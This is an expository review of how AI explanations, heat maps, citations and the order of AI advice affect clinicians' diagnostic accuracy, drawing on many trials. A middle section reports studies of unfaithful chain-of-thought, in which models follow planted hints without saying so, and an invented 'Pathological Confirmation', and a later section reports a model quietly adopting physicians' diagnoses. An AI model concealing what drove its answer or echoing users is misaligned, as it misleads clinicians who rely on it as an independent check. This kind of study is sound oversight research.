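The interviewees also saw two sets of reasons, from different attribution methods, for the same correct prediction that a patient would deteriorate. For one patient, the top factor in one set matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the three factors in the other set did. The clinicians were not very concerned by such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate. That is sensible if the alert only brings a nurse to the bedside, where she will examine the patient anyway,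 but much less so if she uses the listed factors to decide what to treat.

Clinicians can like an explanation without understanding it well. Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said that the charts matched their clinical experience. But one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," and several found the labels and units unclear until somebody explained them. They also asked for the normal range of each measurement, which would be easy to add and would help them compare the chart with the patient.

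Many of these studies are small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared three methods for predicting whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, with ten clinicians, only two of whom thought aloud as they worked. The explanations clinicians say they prefer also may not be the ones they use. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians rated each kind of explanation and how much they looked at it.

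Explanations are probably more useful to the people who build and check a model than to the clinicians who use it. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, used SHAP to show which inputs most influenced its models, so that clinicians could compare them with their own judgement. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that this kind of analysis can expose implausible behaviour in a model. Developers also have time and many cases to compare. A clinician may dismiss a single heat map that highlights the ribs, but a developer who sees the same pattern in a hundred patients over 80 has good reason to suspect that the model is using age.

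Stored explanations could also help with audits. If a hospital finds that a model has been overestimating the risk of sepsis since March, a record of each input's contribution might show that lactate began to count for more that month, perhaps because the laboratory had changed its units. Explanations could be useful for this even if they didn't change any decisions at the bedside.

Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on whether it reflects what the model did, and many don't. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many heat-map methods produced explanations that did not depend on the underlying model, and other work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model had learned a false association. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to their model. Before trusting a method, a developer can do a simple check by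 replacing the model's learned values with random ones and making the heat maps again. If the new maps look much the same as the old ones, the method was showing the outlines of the image rather than how the model works.

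## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write explanations for its own answers, whereas a heat map comes from separate software. The model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

### Four kinds of written support

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and to obtain tissue for diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

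A language model could support its diagnosis in four ways. It could name a diagnosis and then give reasons for it. It could reason step by step before answering (chain of thought), which often makes the answer more accurate. It could write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions with a comment on each. Or it could cite a guideline or paper that the doctor can open.

| Form | What the doctor can check | How it can mislead her |
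|---|---|---|
| Reasons written after the answer | Whether each finding is present and supports the diagnosis | It may leave out findings that count against the diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Whether any step is wrong | A wrong early step can make the later ones look sound |
| Differential diagnosis | Whether an alternative fits better | The right diagnosis may be missing from a list that looks complete |
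| Cited source | Whether the source exists, supports the claim and applies to this patient | The link may reassure her even if she never opens it |

The first two are hard to tell apart in practice. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to diagnose this patient and explain step by step, it named metastatic melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then listed six points in favour. It headed one of them "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contained no pathology result. When they asked for a differential diagnosis, it listed five conditions, none of them melanoma.

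### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a probable continuation of the text so far. After the model has given an answer, a probable continuation is a set of reasons that suit the answer, whether or not they played any part in producing it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself cannot ensure faithfulness.

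Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model generates the answer from a text that includes it. But something else in the text may still have determined the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

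In a clinic, a model might be given a hint, such as a referral letter that says "probably acid reflux" about a man with heart disease. The model could follow the letter but cite only his burning chest pain in its explanation. His doctor would then think she had an independent second opinion, when the model had just repeated the letter's diagnosis.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which two reasoning models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also reports on 12 models with downloadable weights, which write private reasoning before they answer. Words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. A doctor who reads only the answer would therefore usually see no mention of the hint. These figures come from keyword searches, which are a crude method because a model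 can mention a hint without following it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, much as a doctor's note can give her real reasons and omit one. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint causes one plainly illogical step or slightly biases many steps. Regenerating the reasoning from different points can help to show which. A slight bias across many steps would be harder for a doctor to detect when she checks the reasoning, because no single sentence would look wrong to her.

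Other tests cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One earlier study found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though it tested only one type of hint. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model and one kind of question applies to the model it uses and the questions its staff ask.

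*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran four tests on commercial models answering medical exam questions and found that their explanations were often plausible but only weakly faithful. Hints towards a wrong answer substantially lowered the models' accuracy. Physicians rating the explanations distinguished more between the models than lay people did, who rated them all as about equally good.

A language model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. The paper also finds that repeated answers, or answers from different models, can agree even when the reasoning behind them differs or is invented. Asking a second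 model may therefore help to check a diagnosis, but it is a poor way to check the reasoning given for it.

An unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor assess her current patient. If it mentions a raised white cell count, she can check the blood test, and the count is evidence whether or not it influenced the model. Faithfulness matters more when she uses the reasons to predict what the model will do, for example to judge whether a new test result would change its advice or whether to trust it with the next patient.

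### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of a written explanation affects diagnosis. In late 2025, they recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 short cases with CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, including its errors.

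| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step explanations did best, with results 7.2 points above the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points above the differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists in the three groups found the AI about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

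However, the prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. With 20 cases, accuracies of 80% and 75% differ by one correct diagnosis, which may well be luck. If the diagnoses differed only in that case, the difference could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in the correctness of GPT-4's output in two ways, and the results differed. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the standard group's odds of a correct answer. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally correct or incorrect across all formats, the advantage was no longer significant. The step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the differential group 95.8%, the standard group 89.6% and the group without AI 77.6%.

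The second analysis drops the cases where support made the most difference, but in many of those cases, one group had a better diagnosis to copy. The percentages also suggest that the analysis kept only about eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. The analysis could therefore hardly show whether an explanation helps a radiologist catch an error.

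How often radiologists followed GPT-4 is more informative on that point. For the differential diagnosis, radiologists counted as following GPT-4 if they gave the first condition on the list.

| GPT-4's output | Standard answer | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
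| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step explanations or the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists given a differential diagnosis overrode a wrong first choice in 20% to 37% of cases. Step-by-step explanations had their clearest advantage over the standard answer when the diagnosis was right and the explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed the advice in 94% of those cases, although checking the reasoning closely should have made them more doubtful.

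These rates come from few cases, since GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the form. The wrong cases also differed between columns, so some of the gap between 30% and 80% may reflect how tempting particular errors were.

The researchers suggest that the differential diagnosis did badly because five named conditions look like a complete list, which discourages people from thinking of others. The case of the woman with melanoma shows how that could happen. They also think such lists may suit more accurate models, which would omit the right diagnosis less often.

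### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared different ways of presenting the same AI diagnosis. Participants saw the diagnosis with the model's confidence, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. Separate AI models, trained on photographs of skin, made the diagnoses.

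GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph and the diagnosis, and asked only for concise reasons supporting the diagnosis. It supplied them even when the diagnosis was wrong. The explanations could not faithfully reflect how the diagnosis was reached, because GPT-4V had no part in it. The instructions also did not allow GPT-4V to express doubt.

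In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. For each person, the AI was right about 10 of the 12. The participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
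| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, as written reasons had done with Khanna and colleagues' medical students. Compared with the plain diagnosis, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the overall gain was larger with the explanation (7.7 points) than with the plain diagnosis (4.8 points).

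Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the explanation (p = 0.035). In Xu and colleagues' study, almost all the overall improvement came from harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, so the AI mainly saved people from needless worry and did little to help them find cancers.

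Dermatologists who reviewed GPT-4V's explanations rarely found invented signs. Usually the problem was that GPT-4V presented a real but ambiguous feature as evidence. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. The description was accurate, but a reader without medical training would have had trouble seeing why it wasn't enough to diagnose melanoma. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

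In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases, with no patient history, and typed up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and their list included the correct diagnosis in 16.1%.

| What physicians saw | Gain in first diagnosis (points) | Gain in any of three diagnoses (points) |
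|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Every display helped a great deal, but written explanations helped least. Physicians scored 8.1 points lower with them than with the plain diagnosis, though the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4). The evidence therefore doesn't show that explanations were worse than the plain diagnosis, but it gives no reason to think they were better. One benefit was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

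When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. But the physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy could not fall much, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. The researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses to show that they resisted bad advice.

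A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task partly answers this objection. After adjustment, the share classed as deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). However, the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and on such a hard task somebody could easily meet that definition without copying the AI. If a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of the two or three cases it got wrong, she would miss them all about three-quarters of the time.

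The same definition weakens the finding that deferential people had been less accurate without AI. People who are often wrong on their own will also be wrong in most cases the AI gets wrong, and so will look deferential. The sample is also somewhat doubtful, because the published tables include physicians who gave their age as under 18.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half of the participants in each experiment answered first and then saw it, while the other half saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Accuracy on the second answer was practically the same in both orders. It was half a point higher among lay people who had answered first (p = 0.65) and 2 points lower among physicians who had answered first (p = 0.57).

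Deference appeared more common when the AI came first. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians with written explanations. Neither difference was significant after adjustment, and the measure has the problem described above. The preprint's abstract nevertheless reports worse outcomes from seeing wrong advice first. The final abstract, on Stanford's *All Publications* page, suggests only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

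### Why the two experiments point in different directions

Spitzer and colleagues found that written reasoning helped doctors more than a plain answer did, and Xu and colleagues found no such benefit. These findings disagree less than they appear to, because the benefit in the first study could be as low as 0.3 points, and the second study's results for physicians are compatible with a benefit of up to 4.4 points. Both studies had small groups, with 23 to 30 radiologists in each group of the first and roughly 40 physicians per display in the second.

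The two studies also made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues attached explanations to a fixed diagnosis, so they measured the effect of the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt, which changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. Their standard answer also included some explanation. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and in the melanoma case it gave findings and a short argument. Their result may therefore be better evidence about the length of an explanation than about the effect of having one at all.

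Expertise probably mattered as well. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and could compare the explanation with a written case description. The primary care physicians had only a photograph of a disease they could seldom identify, and an explanation that mentions a scaly border is of little use to someone who doesn't know which diseases have one.

The studies also used different instructions to produce the explanations. Xu and colleagues asked for reasons in favour of a given diagnosis, while Spitzer and colleagues let GPT-4 reach its own. A hospital choosing a product can't tell from the word "explanation" which kind it is buying, so it would have to ask the supplier how the software produces the text. Neither study tested a current model. Newer models make fewer errors, but their explanations for wrong answers may be more convincing.

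### Deference to displayed reasoning

Many products now display a model's reasoning as it works. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display encourages people to rely on the model's judgement instead of their own. Text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" resembles a person deliberating, so users may think the software understands. If they also believe it is more expert than they are, they have a reason to defer to it. Some products show only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing", rather than the full reasoning.

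Lack and colleagues argue for discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. Their paper reports no experiment, and the recommendation goes further than the evidence. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw the standard answer. The argument seems stronger for patients, whom Xu and colleagues found easier to sway, and for doctors working outside their specialty.

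### Citations as a means of checking

*Explainability of Large Language Models* notes that users can hardly verify a model's explanation without outside sources. A citation could supply one. If a model recommends a drug dose and links to a guideline, the doctor can check whether the guideline gives that dose and whether it covers patients who, like hers, have kidney disease. This takes time, and many people skip it. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

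The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues provides some evidence on how citations affect physicians' use of answers from their system, CORA.

| | With a supporting citation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to CORA's right answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician was right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 35% | 92% |

Physicians agreed with CORA much more often when its answers had citations, whether CORA was right or wrong. If they had used the citations mainly to check the answers, they should have resisted wrong ones at least as often as they did without citations. Citations would still help on average because CORA was usually right. It was right in 171 of the study's decisions and wrong in 48, so moving from no citations to citations throughout would gain about 74 right answers and lose about 27.

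That calculation assumes the citations caused the difference, which is uncertain. Physicians rated whether each answer had support, so the comparison seems to be between different questions, not random groups. Questions with good sources may differ in other ways, and 48 decisions are very few to divide in two. The rates also don't distinguish physicians who read a source from those who only noticed there was one. A source can also support a wrong answer, for instance if it is out of date or concerns a different kind of patient, and then even a careful reader might accept the answer.

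A better test would show randomly chosen physicians the same right and wrong answers, with and without sources, and record who opened the sources. It could also compare a link to a whole guideline with a link to the exact passage, which would take much less effort to check.

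## Whether the operator should judge first or see the AI first

A doctor may be more willing to make the effort to check a reason or a source if she already has her own answer and the AI contradicts it. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may never form her own. The designer therefore has to decide when a suggestion appears as well as what it contains.

### Five sequences

Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest X-ray that an AI has labelled "pneumonia". The table shows five ways to combine her judgement with the AI's.

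| Sequence | What happens | What it gains | Cost in time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | The label is beside the image when she opens it | Help in every case, including those where she doesn't know she needs it | Usually the least | She starts from a wrong label and stays near it |
| Operator first | She records a diagnosis, sees the label, then keeps or changes her diagnosis | A judgement that the AI has not influenced | She decides twice | She clings to a wrong first answer |
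| AI on request | She reads the image and presses a button if she wants the label | No distraction in easy cases | Only when she asks | She doesn't ask when she is confident and wrong |
| AI as a separate reader | She and the AI judge separately, and other radiologists settle disagreements | Two independent opinions | A discussion for each disagreement | The others dismiss a correct finding because only the AI made it |
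| AI as a sorter | The AI's score decides how many radiologists read the image | Readers' time, which they can spend on riskier cases | Negative, if it works | A cancer with a low score gets less scrutiny |

Real products mix the two approaches. AI Consult comments on what a clinical officer has already typed, so she has often reached a diagnosis by the time a yellow bell appears. Penda's earlier version worked on request, but an officer who doesn't realise she has missed something has no reason to press the button.

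The time required is also less predictable than the table suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of weak spots in the brain's arteries, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. But both radiologists in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* took about 15 seconds longer with the AI. Readers in the first study may have saved some of that time by checking less. The inexperienced readers in that study found every aneurysm with the AI, up from 69%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66% (which could be due to chance).

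### A system that compares two opinions

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the first two sequences in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings rated the AI less useful. That is understandable, since they had already done the work, but their ratings are weak evidence of which order leads to better decisions.

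Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They wrote a long set of instructions that made GPT-4 act as a partner in diagnosis, without retraining the model. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

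The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and received five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before they answered. Another 43 physicians were in the AI-second group.

1. The physician answered the case with her usual reference sources.
2. She pasted the case and her answers into the system.
3. The system gave its own analysis, then a table that combined the two. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence on each side.
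4. She could discuss any of this with the system, and then had to keep or revise her answers.

Physicians in the AI-first group could also open the combined table, but they didn't have to.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who entered only the required text and asked nothing further | 11% | 33% |

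The difference in scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%). The difference in time became significant, at 92 seconds, only after the researchers removed six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the AI-second group, so that analysis no longer compared strictly randomized groups.

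Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians achieved with conventional resources, but that figure comes from the AI-second group's first answers, and the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of the AI-second group's improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case again. After this group saw the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

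The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results, and a median of 89.5% appears elsewhere. By any of these figures, it did much better than the unaided physicians, so whichever order made them follow it more would tend to score higher. The researchers planted no errors and did not separate cases by whether the AI was right. The trial therefore can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice, and that protection is the main reason for asking them to judge first.

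The AI's answer also shifted after it received the physician's. The researchers instructed the system to finish its own analysis before considering her answers, but the instructions and her answers arrived in the same message. To check whether the system had complied, they took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's diagnoses with those that physicians in the AI-second group had made unaided. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received her answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the shares were 52% and 24%.

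This analysis was not planned in advance and covered only two of the six cases, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Everett and colleagues connect it with the known tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who finds her own three diagnoses on the AI's list may mistake the overlap for independent confirmation. A product can avoid this by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and revealing it once the physician has recorded hers. This is a much stronger safeguard than sending the model her diagnoses and telling it to ignore them.

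### Making people think before they accept

Requiring operators to give their own answer before they see the AI's is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement. Medicine already had others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used forcing functions with AI suggestions. They suspected that people form a general opinion of the AI and apply it to every case instead of weighing each explanation on its merits.

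In their experiment, 199 US adults recruited online looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds while shown a message that the AI was processing the image, or had to click to see the suggestion.

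| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance without changing overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%, while their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 19 points. That is a better trade-off than most displays achieve. It suggests that people did not simply become more suspicious of everything, which would have made them reject right and wrong suggestions more often to a similar degree. But they still did far worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI.

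The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer requiring a first answer over a delay or a button. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be chance. In a hospital, the staff who most need forcing might therefore be those who don't enjoy such work, and it might help them least.

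A newer test with medical participants was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

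Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall, and in the last block participants who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the percentages of wrong suggestions that participants rejected. The unaided answers of the group that judged first stayed about as accurate as before, so its members were giving up correct answers because the AI's suggestions differed.

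Their confidence in those unaided answers also fell, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without a prompt. However, the last block was an odd test because its sounds and pictures came from different recordings, and nobody can tell how much that contributed. Also, few real systems go from 90% to nothing within 40 cases.

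Other studies found the opposite, that operators cling to their first answer. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, for example, clinicians answered first and then kept about half of the mistakes that GPT-5 could have corrected. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that advice given after the physician has answered draws attention to the contradiction between the two and can threaten a senior expert's professional identity. An operator who answers first has to resolve any disagreement with the AI, and she may side with whichever of the two she considers more reliable. How good she believes the AI to be may therefore matter more than the order. Xu and colleagues' experiments, which found practically no difference in accuracy between the two orders, fit this view.

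Even if requiring a first answer doesn't reduce errors, it gives the hospital a record of what its staff would have decided without the AI. The hospital needs that record to measure reliance on the AI and to notice whether unaided skill is declining. Schlicker and colleagues also think a required first answer may help preserve that skill. However, staff have to decide twice in every case, so a unit that only wants the record could ask for a first answer in one case out of ten.

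A system can also show a question instead of an answer. For the infant in Nairobi, it might have shown, "What besides fever could explain this heart rate?" Everett and colleagues trace a related idea to the early 1980s, when researchers built programs that criticised a physician's plan instead of proposing one. A question gives the doctor nothing to copy and makes her return to the patient. But it can still lead her towards a particular conclusion, and it is little help if she doesn't know the answer. None of the experiments above tested this approach.

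### Showing material to check the label against

Forcing people to think does little good if they have no new information to consider. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to supply it with example images. If their AI labels a chest X-ray "pneumothorax" (air around a lung), the screen also shows four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as pneumothorax. The name refers to two checks, because the system has to retrieve suitable examples and the doctor has to recognise the same disease in her patient's image. Unlike a heat map, the examples aren't meant to show how the model worked.

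Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each display. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the images correctly. The last column of the table combines the other two.

| What physicians saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Label | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Label and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
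| Label and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70% for physicians shown the examples, but that figure covers only the images the AI got right. Across all images, their accuracy was about 55%, three points higher than with the label alone. The margin of error for each figure in the middle columns is around 12 points or more. With every version, physicians scored below the 67% they would have reached by copying the AI.

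The examples were meant to help physicians verify the label, but they made no difference when the label was wrong. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise in those cases, because they did about as well as without AI. But physicians got only 24% of those images right unaided, so they had little expertise to rely on, and the AI could not have lowered their accuracy much. One possible weakness of the design is that all four examples show the disease the AI has named, and a doctor looking for resemblances will probably find some. Showing four examples of the next most likely diagnosis beside them would let her compare the two, though the experiment did not test such a display.

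Among diagnoses in which physicians had little confidence, about 30% were right with the examples, compared with 15% with the label alone. This is the most promising result, but even it is hard to interpret, because the examples may have changed which diagnoses physicians felt unsure about.

### Separate readers

In all the sequences described so far, the operator eventually sees the AI's answer and must decide what to do with it. Breast screening allows an alternative, because many programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram and hold a meeting about doubtful cases.

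In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see its results, and that any examination with a high enough score went to the meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie reports that the AI with one radiologist performed on par with two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. Hiding the AI's results prevents anchoring during the first reading, but they still influence people at the meeting, who have to decide whether to believe a finding that only the AI made.

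### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme, used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure.

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of examinations received each score.
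2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images without the AI's marks and then again with them.
4. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, their instructions were to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. If the AI failed to process an examination, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

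In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. If one radiologist reads 90% of examinations and two read the other 10%, the average falls from 2 readings per woman to 1.1, a reduction of 45%. An interim analysis of 80,000 women found a reduction of 44.3%, with meetings included.

The main question was whether the saving would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

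| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. It met that limit, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 and the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) stayed below 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). We can safely conclude that the new procedure found more cancers with much less reading and did not lead to many more interval cancers.

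The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and even those would raise the sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

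Programmes outside the trial also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. With AI-assisted reading in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the amount of reading fell by 33.5%. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

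### Why sorting is different from advising

Advice affects a decision only if the operator considers it, but a sorting score takes effect before anyone has looked at the case. The score can therefore save time even if every radiologist distrusts it. Its value depends mainly on how well it ranks the cases and how much the second reader would have added.

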